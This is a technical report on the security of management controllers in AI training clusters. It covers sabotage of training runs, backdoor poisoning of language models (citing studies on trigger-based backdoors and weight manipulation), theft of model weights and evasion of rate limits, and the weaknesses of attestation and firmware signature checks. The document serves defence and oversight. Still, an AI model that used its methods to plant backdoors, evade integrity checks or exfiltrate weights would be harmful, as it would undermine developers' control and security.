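### Altering the host's software before it boots

To interfere with a run this way, an attacker needs control of the BMC, a restart, and enough knowledge of the operator's training software to change it without crashing it. NVIDIA's security team achieved the first two on one of the company's own machines. An attacker with all three controls everything the host does in the run, including which text it loads, which gradients it sends and what it writes to a checkpoint.

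A restart or a changed Secure Boot value could reveal the attack. The machines in a training cluster normally run identical software, so one altered host should differ from thousands of others. The comparison has to be made from outside the host, because an attacker who controls its operating system can make it report the expected files.

### Altering memory during the run

An attack through the host's memory needs no restart, but it depends on the hardware. Nobody has publicly shown that the BMC on an NVIDIA compute tray can access its host's memory as the iLO 4 can. An IOMMU should block such access, as should confidential computing, which encrypts memory in use.

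The attacker would also need to know where the next batch of text sits in memory, what format it is in, and when the GPUs will read it. It would be easier to change the host's running code once, as Périgaud and colleagues did when they inserted code into a Linux kernel through the BMC, and let that code find the data. A large checkpoint can be terabytes in size, too much for a BMC to rewrite at the roughly 1 MB per second Synacktiv measured, though the BMC could still change a small part of it.

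The host's logs would probably show nothing. The owner would have to notice that the result of a step doesn't match its inputs.

### Altering device firmware and operating limits

Someone with a BMC login can start a GPU firmware update, but the update would interrupt the run, and installing altered firmware would require NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in the signature check. No public case of this is known.

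Operating limits are an easier target. In a synchronous run every worker waits for the slowest, so lowering one machine's power limit can slow the whole cluster. This takes little knowledge, and on some products a low-privilege BMC account may be enough. An operator could find the slow machine by comparing step times, but this wouldn't show whether the cause was an attacker or a failing fan.

Supplying a processor with the wrong voltage can make it compute wrong results. Chen and Oswald demonstrated this on a server's main processor in PMFault, but nobody has published a version that reaches GPUs through a BMC. The effects of such an attack would probably resemble those of a worn-out chip. *TrainSDC* (2026), which deliberately injected faults into training, found that some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage. The errors that looked largest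 at first were not necessarily the most harmful. An attacker could therefore use such faults to damage a model, but would struggle to control what kind of damage they did.

Few engineers would suspect such an attacker of sabotage, because real hardware faults can also corrupt results. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 GPUs at ByteDance that silently produced wrong results. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of such devices, and engineers often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they suspected the hardware.

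### Resets and damage

To simply disrupt a run, an attacker needs no knowledge of AI, only an account that can control the power or access to the fleet software that holds the logins. The time lost depends on how the run handles failures. Google's system continues on the remaining chips and loses tens of seconds per interruption. Without this feature, a run could lose ten minutes or more waiting for replacement machines, so an attacker who reset one machine every ten minutes could stop it almost completely. Excess voltage of the kind that destroyed Chen and Oswald's processors would disable machines permanently.

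The operator would notice the disruption at once but might not recognise it as an attack. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's figure of about one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, or eight or nine a day. One or two extra resets a day would be hard to distinguish from those failures.

### What a hidden behaviour takes

A more patient saboteur might want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Most research on planting backdoors during training has changed the training data, and the amount needed can be small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough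 and 100 were not, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviours more complex than producing gibberish need more documents, or whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

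In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer through text commands. They included poisoned documents in the pretraining text to make the models run one fixed, harmful command when a trigger appeared. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text, about 500,000 documents, produced a backdoor that survived all the post-training.

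The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text in the user's request, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts. When it was a rare string planted in the input, the rate was 10.5 percent. A single run with the rare string and 2,500 documents gave 1.4 percent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so routine evaluation would not have found the backdoor. The planted behaviour was a fixed response, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an adaptable one, such as adding subtle flaws to whatever code the model is writing, could be planted as durably.

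One compromised machine could supply these quantities. In a run with 1,000 workers, each worker reads 0.1 percent of the text, the share that Hu and colleagues poisoned. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 1.7 MB at four bytes per token, so even a slow BMC could write them into memory within seconds. An attacker might not need the BMC, though, because anyone can post poisoned text on the web and hope it ends up in the training data. Control of a host would mainly help an attacker get past the developer's filters, choose when the model sees the text, or reach the post-training data, which developers usually keep private.

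Random corruption is a much weaker attack. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted text. The loss of quality was roughly C·ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share of the text, and C and a varied with model size and training stage. This damage depends on the share of bad text, whereas the gibberish backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents. One worker in 1,000 loading nonsense would therefore probably do little harm.

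An attacker could also change the weights directly. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a 1-billion-parameter model split among four participants, one of them malicious. The malicious participant prepared a backdoored version of its part in advance and added the difference a little at a time during training. The finished model answered 94 percent of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger, and more than 60 percent even after further safety training. When the participant instead added the whole change at the start, the safety training erased it.

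The attack only worked because the participant had the original model and knew which layers it held. An outsider attacking a model trained from scratch would have no finished model to prepare with, and the weights would change at every step. Fine-tuning a public model is more exposed, but if each worker holds a full copy, changing the weights on one would make it differ from the others.

A state can delay a rival's model with a stolen password. To plant a useful behaviour, it would need control of the host or its data, a method tested on a similar model, and some confidence that later training won't remove the behaviour. Most outsiders would therefore probably choose disruption. Members of a consortium may be better placed to plant a backdoor, because they may already know the software, the data and the model's design, and may hold administrator accounts. A member would also gain more from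 a backdoor than from a delay, which would hurt every member.

### Checks that do not rely on the controller

An owner who cannot be sure of the BMCs can still check their effects on the run, for example by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. Whoever prepares the training text can hash it on their own machines before delivering it. Comparing those hashes with hashes of the stored files would later expose tampering in storage, but not text that was poisoned before it was hashed, or a change made in memory after a host had checked the file.

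Checkpoints are easier to protect because every worker should hold the same weights. Several workers, on hosts that different people manage, could each hash the weights in their GPUs, and a separate machine could compare the results with the saved file. No one has published a test of this against a hostile BMC, but the extra computing looks manageable. To find faulty GPUs, Zheng and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same text and compared hashes of their intermediate results. The check slowed the run by 3 percent.

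An auditor can also rerun part of the training and compare the results. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from the same weights and the declared batch of text, recomputing one step for the last layers of the model, and rejecting the update if it differs from the recomputed one by more than a set amount. This takes about a third as long as a normal training step. The tests covered only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and batches with at least 10 percent poisoned text, a far higher share than a few hundred documents scattered through a run. The method also accepts a poisoned batch if the trainer declares it truthfully, so it depends on independent hashes of the data.

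An exact comparison would be stricter because it leaves no margin for hiding a small change, but GPUs often give slightly different results for the same calculation, for example when they add numbers in a different order. Zheng and colleagues removed these differences at ByteDance with no measurable loss of speed. The auditor may not need the same hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, though only for models of up to 117 million parameters. In *Hawkeye* (2026), which has a similar goal, the auditor repeats GPU calculations on an ordinary processor.

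How much the auditor must rerun depends on how often the attacker interferes. A run of 1,000 workers and 100,000 steps has 100 million worker-steps (one worker's part of one step). If the attacker alters k of them and the auditor reruns a random share s of all worker-steps, the chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − (1 − s)^k. The figures below assume that the auditor compares the rerun results with the originals exactly.

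| What the attacker alters | Altered worker-steps | Reruns for a 95% chance of detection | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, throughout the run | 100,000 | about 3,000 | 0.003% |
| One worker, for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | about 300,000 | 0.3% |
| 250 documents, each in a different step | 250 | about 1.2 million | 1.2% |

Continuous interference therefore takes little computation to catch, while a brief, well-planned change takes a lot. The auditor also needs the weights from just before each sampled step, and checking only steps that follow a checkpoint would let the attacker know which steps to avoid. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a "shadow" worker that repeats a different worker's calculation at every step and comparing the two gradients during averaging. With 1,000 workers, this adds about 0.1 percent more computation. It would almost certainly catch continuous interference,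 but would have only about a 22 percent chance of catching the 250 documents.

The reruns must take place on machines with separate management. Several recent systems check for faults inside the cluster. *SCOUT* (2026) repeats selected work between training steps and compares the machines' results, while *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step. Both are useful against broken hardware, which behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but a compromised host could detect the test and return correct results.

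Restart alarms would help against attacks that go through the boot process, provided they ignore ordinary failures. Google saw hardware interruptions several times an hour during its run. It also repeated about 0.25 percent of steps because the results looked suspicious, and found real corruption in only 6 percent of those cases. An alarm for every restart would soon be useless. Operators could instead match each restart to a known fault or planned maintenance. They could use records from the job scheduler and the network switches, because a compromised BMC could edit its own log. An attacker who used direct memory access would not trigger the alarm.

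## Could a compromised controller copy the model's weights?

No theft of model weights through a BMC appears to have been publicly reported. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, lists management networks among the routes a thief could use. Whether a BMC would be enough has to be inferred from what researchers have made these controllers do. The thief would have to find a readable copy of the weights, then move a very large file out of the building before anyone noticed.

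The known leaks were simpler than an attack through a controller. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, both of which seem to have leaked through people who already had the files.

### Where the weights are readable

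A training cluster holds readable weights in up to three places.

| Place | When the weights are there | How a BMC might reach them | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | From each checkpoint until someone deletes it | Restart the server from another disk image and read its disks | Encryption, if the key is elsewhere |
| Host memory | While a host saves or loads a checkpoint | Direct memory access, on models that have it | IOMMU or memory encryption |
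| GPU memory | Throughout the run | Only through the host's software | Confidential computing |

Storage is probably the easiest target, because checkpoints stay there for weeks and the storage servers have BMCs too. Disk encryption does little against an attacker who already controls a compute host, because the storage system sends that host any checkpoint it has permission to load.

A compromised controller would have difficulty copying a whole model from host memory. At the 1 MB per second that Synacktiv measured on HPE's iLO 4, copying 2 TB would take about 23 days, but a checkpoint probably passes through memory in minutes. The attacker would therefore get fragments of many checkpoints, each a slightly different version of the model. Inserting code into the host's operating system to copy the checkpoint file would be more practical.

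An attacker who controls the host can copy the weights without reading GPU memory directly, because the host's software copies them out of the GPUs every time it saves a checkpoint.

Some copies of the weights may be outside the cluster. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, though this is becoming less common. A thief could then steal the weights from a laptop instead of attacking a BMC.

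### How long the copying takes

A thief who can send R bits per second needs 8Pb/R seconds to copy a model with P parameters of b bytes each. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. A 1 Gbit/s management port could send that in about 4.4 hours. Limiting the rate to 10 Mbit/s would increase the time to about 18.5 days.

One trillion parameters is a reasonable round number for 2026, but the largest models may be bigger, and their developers generally don't publish their sizes. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes the GB300 NVL72 rack as designed for models with more than a trillion parameters. NVIDIA recently tested its security features with Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters. Copying time grows in proportion to model size, so a model with five trillion parameters would take about three months to copy at 10 Mbit/s.

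Limiting the rate of each port is not enough, because a thief can use many BMCs at once. If 100 BMCs each send 10 Mbit/s, together they send 1 Gbit/s, and copying the model again takes 4.4 hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 compute trays. If all their BMCs took part, each would need to send only 400 bits per second to copy the model in 18.5 days, a rate low enough to hide among ordinary temperature readings.

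The limit therefore has to apply to everything that leaves the site. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The defender doesn't need to know which BMC has the implant, or whether there is one.

An operator can easily leave the management network out of this total, strictly limiting the training network while keeping a fast link open for administrators. A BMC can also act as a bridge. A compromised host with no outside connection of its own could pass data to the BMC through a virtual disk or network card.

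The device that enforces the limit needs protection too. An attacker who takes over a firewall can remove a limit set in its software, and some network appliances contain a BMC themselves. RAND suggests physical limits, such as cables that cannot carry data faster than a certain rate.

### How far a thief could shrink the file

A thief could use a compressed or partial copy. Developers often run models with four bits per parameter instead of 16, which cuts the 2 TB to 0.5 TB, and RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would do the same. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

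Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) went further in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and spend computing time repairing it. They split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical values, and then compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After a simulated theft, they rebuilt the model and trained it on one billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text in its original training.

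This reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter and lowered its accuracy on a standard knowledge test by 1.6 percent. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The same repair applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than chance, so the knowledge came from the stolen file.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and they did not repair and test that model. The thief would also have to compress the weights before sending them out. A BMC has roughly the computing power of an old phone, so the thief would need the host's processors or GPUs, and an operator might notice the extra load.

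A slower theft gives defenders more time to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' simple model, if defenders have a chance p of noticing the theft each day, a theft that lasts T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 5 percent daily chance of detection, a theft that takes 18.5 days succeeds about 39 percent of the time. Shrinking the file 16-fold cuts the theft to a little over a day and raises the chance of success to 94 percent. Brown and colleagues were considering a thief who hides data in a public chatbot's answers, but the formula works for any slow leak.

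### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with about 30 experts, provides the usual framework for deciding how strict such limits should be. It defines five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop. For each level, the table lists some of the measures relevant to copying weights.

| Level | Attackers | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights where possible |
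| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Allow access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit the total output in hardware and use confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network |

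At SL4, RAND proposes limiting the total data that leaves the protected area each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or an average of about 25 kbit/s. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network, including data on disks and paper.

| Size of the stolen copy | 1 Gbit/s port | 10 Mbit/s for the site | 50 GB a month | 100 GB a year |
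|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (16 bits per parameter) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 40 months | 20 years |
| 0.5 TB (4 bits) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 10 months | 5 years |
| 125 GB (16-fold compression) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 months | 15 months |
| 20 GB (100-fold compression) | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours | 12 days | 10 weeks |

For a model of this size, the SL5 figure of 50 GB a month, or 600 GB a year, is looser than the SL4 example. RAND offsets this with other rules at SL5, such as requiring several people to approve each release of data. RAND also tells defenders to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. With that correction, the 5 percent limit for a 2 TB model falls to 10 GB a year, so even a 20 GB copy would take two years.

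RAND's experts disagreed about output limits more than about most measures. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The harm to legitimate use is a serious concern for a company whose customers download answers all day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* partly addresses this concern, because text compresses far better than weights, so a defender can set a tighter limit than the raw traffic suggests. A cluster used only for training sends out less data, mainly logs and measurements, so a strict limit should disrupt it less.

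A strict limit on transferring the weights is hard for a consortium to keep, because each member may expect a copy of the finished weights and some may want to train across sites in several countries. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force that includes staff from AI companies, requires every system with direct access to the weights to be in an enclave at a single facility. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible and list the problem as an open question.

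A defence can be much cheaper if it tolerates a small leak. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a data centre whose owner may have hidden transmitters in the servers. Sending out a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kbit/s would take more than three years, so inspectors would not have to find every faint channel.

Others have since built on RAND's advice. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the AI company Anthropic limits its outgoing traffic. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, says that operators of some high-security AI data centres can limit traffic at the gateways. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology,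 including one-way links, is now enough to build an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. Training at SL5 remains unsolved.

### A key fits under any limit

A 32-byte storage key can leave the site in about a hundredth of a second under the 25 kbit/s limit, and a person could write it on paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. If the thief already has an encrypted checkpoint from a backup, a stolen disk or a transfer between sites, the key is as useful as the 2 TB of weights.

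BMCs are well placed to steal keys, as the NotPetya experiment showed. They may not even need memory access, because when an administrator types a disk's passphrase into the BMC's remote console, the keystrokes pass through the BMC.

The defence is to keep keys out of any memory that the host or its BMC can read. Under RAND's SL4, the protected hardware generates the key that encrypts the weights and never releases it. That hardware should run only code that auditors have checked and signed, and the code must be unable to output the key or the weights. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a separate security chip for keys inside each AI accelerator. In their design, data reaches the accelerator encrypted and is decrypted only after the accelerator has blocked host access to its own memory. The accelerator encrypts the results before the host can access them.

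Ideas, like keys, can take up very little data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the know-how behind a model can pass in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A BMC can capture its host's screen, and no practical limit on outgoing data would stop it from sending a single screenshot of the right page. A consortium that wants to protect its training methods as well as its weights therefore cannot rely on such a limit for the methods.

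### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is working on it. The processor encrypts what it writes to main memory and isolates the owner's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the machine's administrators cannot read. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation in the GB200 and GB300 racks, the process works as follows, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*:

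1. The owner's program starts in a TEE on the host, still without any secrets.
2. The GPU signs a report with a private key that NVIDIA built into the chip, and the processor supplies measurements of its own.
3. NVIDIA's attestation service compares both with known good values.
4. If they match, the owner can send the key that decrypts the weights.

A BMC should be unable to read the protected memory of a confidential AI server. It probably keeps most of its other abilities, such as cutting the power, lowering the operating limits or starting a firmware update, although no published test seems to have checked this on such a server. Changed GPU firmware should show up in the next attestation, but NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at start-up. Voltage attacks are harder to rule out, because PMFault defeated SGX, an older kind of TEE, and nobody has shown whether newer kinds resist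 it.

NVIDIA's support for protecting large training runs is incomplete or unclear. On its eight-GPU Blackwell machines, protection covers up to eight GPUs and encrypts the NVLink traffic between them. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, which manufacturers are now producing in volume, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. An owner can also run this rack without virtual machines and keep the infrastructure provider outside the protected area, which would suit a consortium whose cluster is in one member's data centre.

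It is unclear how fully the GB200 and GB300 racks support confidential computing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, calls Vera Rubin the first platform to extend it across a whole rack, yet Supermicro advertises it on the GB300 NVL72. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, only the small GB10 chip lacks the feature, which implies that the GB200 has it. All three could be true if the older racks can protect some of their GPUs but not the whole rack as one unit. Buyers should get written confirmation of what a rack supports.

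Even Vera Rubin's protection is described for a single rack, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 1,389 racks. Traffic between racks would need separate encryption, and NVIDIA has not published measurements of a training run protected across many racks. It tested a finished model on one type of eight-GPU machine, where protection reduced output by 1 to 7.5 percent. Encryption slows transfers between the host and its GPUs, and training may move more data that way than running a finished model does, for example when saving a checkpoint.

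Blackwell's protection also depends on the host's processor. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the GPU relies on the processor's TEE to keep others out of its memory and to check its code, so an attacker who breaks that TEE may gain access to the GPU as well. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer accelerators that block unauthorized access themselves, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does.

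### Someone standing beside the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat these protections with cheap equipment. Each starts with someone fitting a small circuit board between a server's processor and a memory module. The attacks exploit a shortcut in the memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result. An attacker who can watch or redirect the traffic can therefore learn from repetitions.

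Battering RAM uses a board costing about $50 that behaves normally while the server starts and later redirects memory traffic. It worked against TEEs from both Intel and AMD. WireTap only observes this traffic, and it recovered the secret key with which an Intel processor signs its attestation reports. Both attacks need DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail is a similar attack on newer servers with DDR5 memory, and it costs less than $1,000. It also showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

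With such a key, an attacker can forge a report from an unprotected machine. The owner's software checks the report, finds nothing wrong and sends the key that decrypts the weights. Reading the host's memory through the BMC would then work again.

A remote hacker can't install a circuit board, because that requires physical access to the server. In a consortium, the member that hosts the cluster employs technicians who routinely open servers and replace memory modules. A few minutes with one machine might be enough to install the board, and the forged reports could come from somewhere else later.

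Chip makers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks like this. RAND wrote in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against them, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote in 2026 that commercial products still exclude them. The 2025 researchers tested Intel and AMD processors. The same boards may not work in NVIDIA's GB200 and Vera Rubin racks, which use NVIDIA's own processors. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. An option in RAND's SL5 goes further and keeps the weights permanently inside a sealed, tamper-proof device that can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for outputting the weights. No such device was available at the time, and RAND recommended developing one.

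## How can anyone tell what firmware a controller is running?

Administrators usually check a BMC's firmware version through its web page, IPMI or Redfish. The firmware itself reports the version, so altered firmware can give any version its author chose, as iLOBleed did after it blocked an update. Checking the version independently requires evidence from something the firmware cannot change, such as a separate security chip, a reader that an inspector connects to the flash chip, or a copy of the firmware that somebody else has built from the source code.

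The main official guidance is SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2018. It recommends that manufacturers protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and provide a way to restore a good version. Without a way to restore it, a BMC that refused to start altered firmware would remain unusable. The guidelines also cover "critical data", meaning settings that a device needs to stay secure.

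### Signed updates and secure boot

With a digital signature, a BMC can check that an update came from its manufacturer. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key in every BMC. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, a study by the firmware security company Binarly, describes what Supermicro's boards do when an administrator uploads new firmware:

1. The BMC takes the public key from its own flash chip and the signature from the uploaded file.
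2. It reads a table in the file that lists the file's regions, such as the boot loader and the Linux kernel. It then computes one hash over all the regions that count as signed.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against this hash, and installs the file only if they match.

This check protects the BMC only during an update. Someone who writes to the flash chip another way, for example through an open ASPEED bridge or with a clip on the chip itself, bypasses it. Secure boot therefore repeats the check every time the BMC starts.

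*HPE iLO 5 security*, by Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, traces how HPE's iLO 5 controller boots. Permanent code in the chip loads a small boot loader, which loads a second one. The second loads the kernel, and the kernel loads the programs that administrators use. Each stage should check the next before running it. The permanent code is the root of trust because nobody can rewrite it after the chip leaves the factory.

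HPE advertised this "silicon root of trust" as a main feature of its Gen10 servers. In 2018 the same three researchers found a flaw in it, CVE-2018-7113, that let them load their own version of the last stage. HPE fixed the flaw in version 1.37. The last stage includes the program that checks and installs updates, so an attacker who replaced it could also have controlled whether HPE's next fix was installed.

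Supermicro's X13SEM-F board, which also has a root of trust, checked even less, verifying only the boot loader at start-up. Ivanov installed a modified kernel on the board and used its debugging pins to watch the kernel run. A buyer who reads "root of trust" in a specification should therefore ask which start-up stages it covers.

### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot produces no evidence that an owner in another city could examine. Measured boot does, by keeping a record. Before each stage runs, the stage before it computes a hash of the new code and mixes it into a protected register R:

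R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The final value depends on every stage and their order. Altered code cannot restore the expected value, because its hash went into the register before it started.

On NVIDIA's AI servers, external root-of-trust chips (ERoTs) do much of this work. These small security processors sit beside the parts they protect, including the BMC, the HMC and the main processors. An ERoT checks the firmware in a part's flash chip before letting the part start, and it can report the result.

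The report uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from DMTF, the body behind Redfish. An exchange between an owner's computer and an ERoT goes like this:

1. The owner's computer asks for the chip's certificates, which lead back to one that the manufacturer controls.
2. It sends a new random number and asks for the measurements.
3. The chip returns the hashes of the firmware, with a signature that covers both the hashes and the random number. The signing key never leaves the chip.
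4. The owner's computer checks the certificates, the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved ones.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a report that the chip signed before the tampering. On NVIDIA's machines, the request can travel through Redfish, and so through the suspect BMC. A compromised BMC could block the report but could not alter it without invalidating the signature, so an owner should treat a missing report as a failed check.

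A compromised BMC could also forward the request to a clean machine and return that machine's genuine report. To catch this, the owner has to record each server's certificate when the server arrives and reject any report signed with a different one.

Attestation also covers only what the BMC loaded when it last started, which may have been a year ago. An attacker who gets in through a flaw in the running software, such as one of the OpenBMC flaws of 2026, can work in the BMC's memory without changing anything the root of trust measured. Restarting the BMC removes the attacker, but the flaw remains until the owner updates the software.

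### Open designs

The owner has to take an ERoT on trust because its design is secret and it runs its own firmware, which NVIDIA signs and an administrator can update through the BMC. Two projects address the secrecy with open designs. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began in 2022, is a block that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip. OpenTitan, which Google and partners announced in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip that can sit beside a BMC as an ERoT does.

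Caliptra ties a device's keys to its firmware. It starts from a secret in the chip and derives a new secret for each stage:

S_next = KDF(S_current, H(next stage))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns its inputs into a key from which the inputs cannot be recovered. Changing a firmware stage changes its secret and the signing keys derived from that secret, so the altered firmware cannot sign as the genuine firmware, even on the same chip.

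Each member of a consortium could have its own engineers study these published designs, but they could not easily confirm that the chip in the rack matches them. Checking requires grinding down sample chips and photographing the layers under a microscope, which destroys the samples and leaves the chips in use unexamined.

### A year of fixes at Supermicro

The signature check is ordinary software and can be hard to get right, as Supermicro's shows. Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, according to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*. Binarly (2025) classed it as a design flaw in the check.

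The check was flawed because the BMC took the table of signed regions from the uploaded file, so whoever made the file decided which parts the BMC would hash. An attacker could keep the genuine code in an unused part of the file, point the table at it, and put altered code where the BMC would run it. The hash would still match the signature, so the BMC would accept the file and run the altered code.

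Exploiting the flaw required administrator access to the BMC. An administrator can already do a lot, but the exploit would also give the attacker a foothold that survives a password change and a clean operating system install. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, a news article, compares the possible result to iLOBleed.

Supermicro released its first fix in January 2025. Binarly got around that fix and the next one.

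| Flaw | Public | Board studied | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F | The file's own table decided what the BMC hashed |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | The first fix limited the table's entries, but the BMC still accepted a substitute table |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | Different code on this board had the original fault |
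| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | The second fix removed the limits that the first had added |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | The fix made the table cover itself, but covering one byte was enough |

Throughout 2025, an attacker could bypass the signature check even if the owner installed every update on the day it came out. The check was also one of the two protections against Chen and Oswald's voltage attacks on the X12 generation. An attacker who bypassed it might have been able to remove the other, though nobody has published a test of this.

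Supermicro's *Security Center* lists the last two flaws under January 2026, when the company released patches. Ivanov (2026) examined the new code in *Have you patched?* and concluded that the problem was solved. The BMC now accepts each region only at a fixed place, so moving signed code changes the hash. It also rejects older releases, because their kernels are in places it no longer allows.

Ivanov had two reservations. First, Supermicro had not changed its signing key, so the old, flawed releases still have valid signatures, and only the layout rules stop an attacker from installing them. Second, on the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the previous ones ran in a protected environment beside it. An attacker with full rights on the BMC could therefore switch off the new checks. This second reservation is serious because the attack begins with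 high privileges on the BMC.

An earlier problem that Binarly found on the same board was also still unresolved in September 2025. The board checked parts of the firmware at start-up using test keys, which manufacturers use during development and have less reason to guard.

### Updates and settings without a signature

Supermicro's firmware had a signature to check. Moore describes five other checks that failed, in firmware from vendors he identifies only by letters, and says none of the five established who had made the file. One vendor's update had only a CRC32, a checksum that catches accidental damage but can be recomputed by anyone who changes the file. Another checked a signature against a public key in a file that a user could replace, so an attacker could supply a key and a matching signature. A third had a memory error in the checking code.

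The most awkward case for an inspector is CVE-2026-65221, which does not involve firmware. Administrators can save a BMC's settings to an archive and restore them later, such as after replacing a board. Moore found a BMC that accepted such an archive without a signature. A doctored archive could place a file on the BMC that ran with full rights at every start. The software computed a checksum over the archive but ignored the result. Several layers of scrambling made the format hard to read but did not show who had written the archive.

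Moore confirmed this on about four generations of the product and rated the risk medium. A reset does not remove the file. The vendor's signature on the firmware stays valid, and a measurement that covers only code would match the approved value. NIST's "critical data" rules are meant to prevent this sort of change. An owner would have to ask whether a BMC's attestation includes its settings, and owners of this product may not know to ask, because the slides withhold the vendor's name. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* promises details of each flaw when its disclosure process ends.

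### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the code is harmless, that the signer knew what was in it, or that the signer acted freely.

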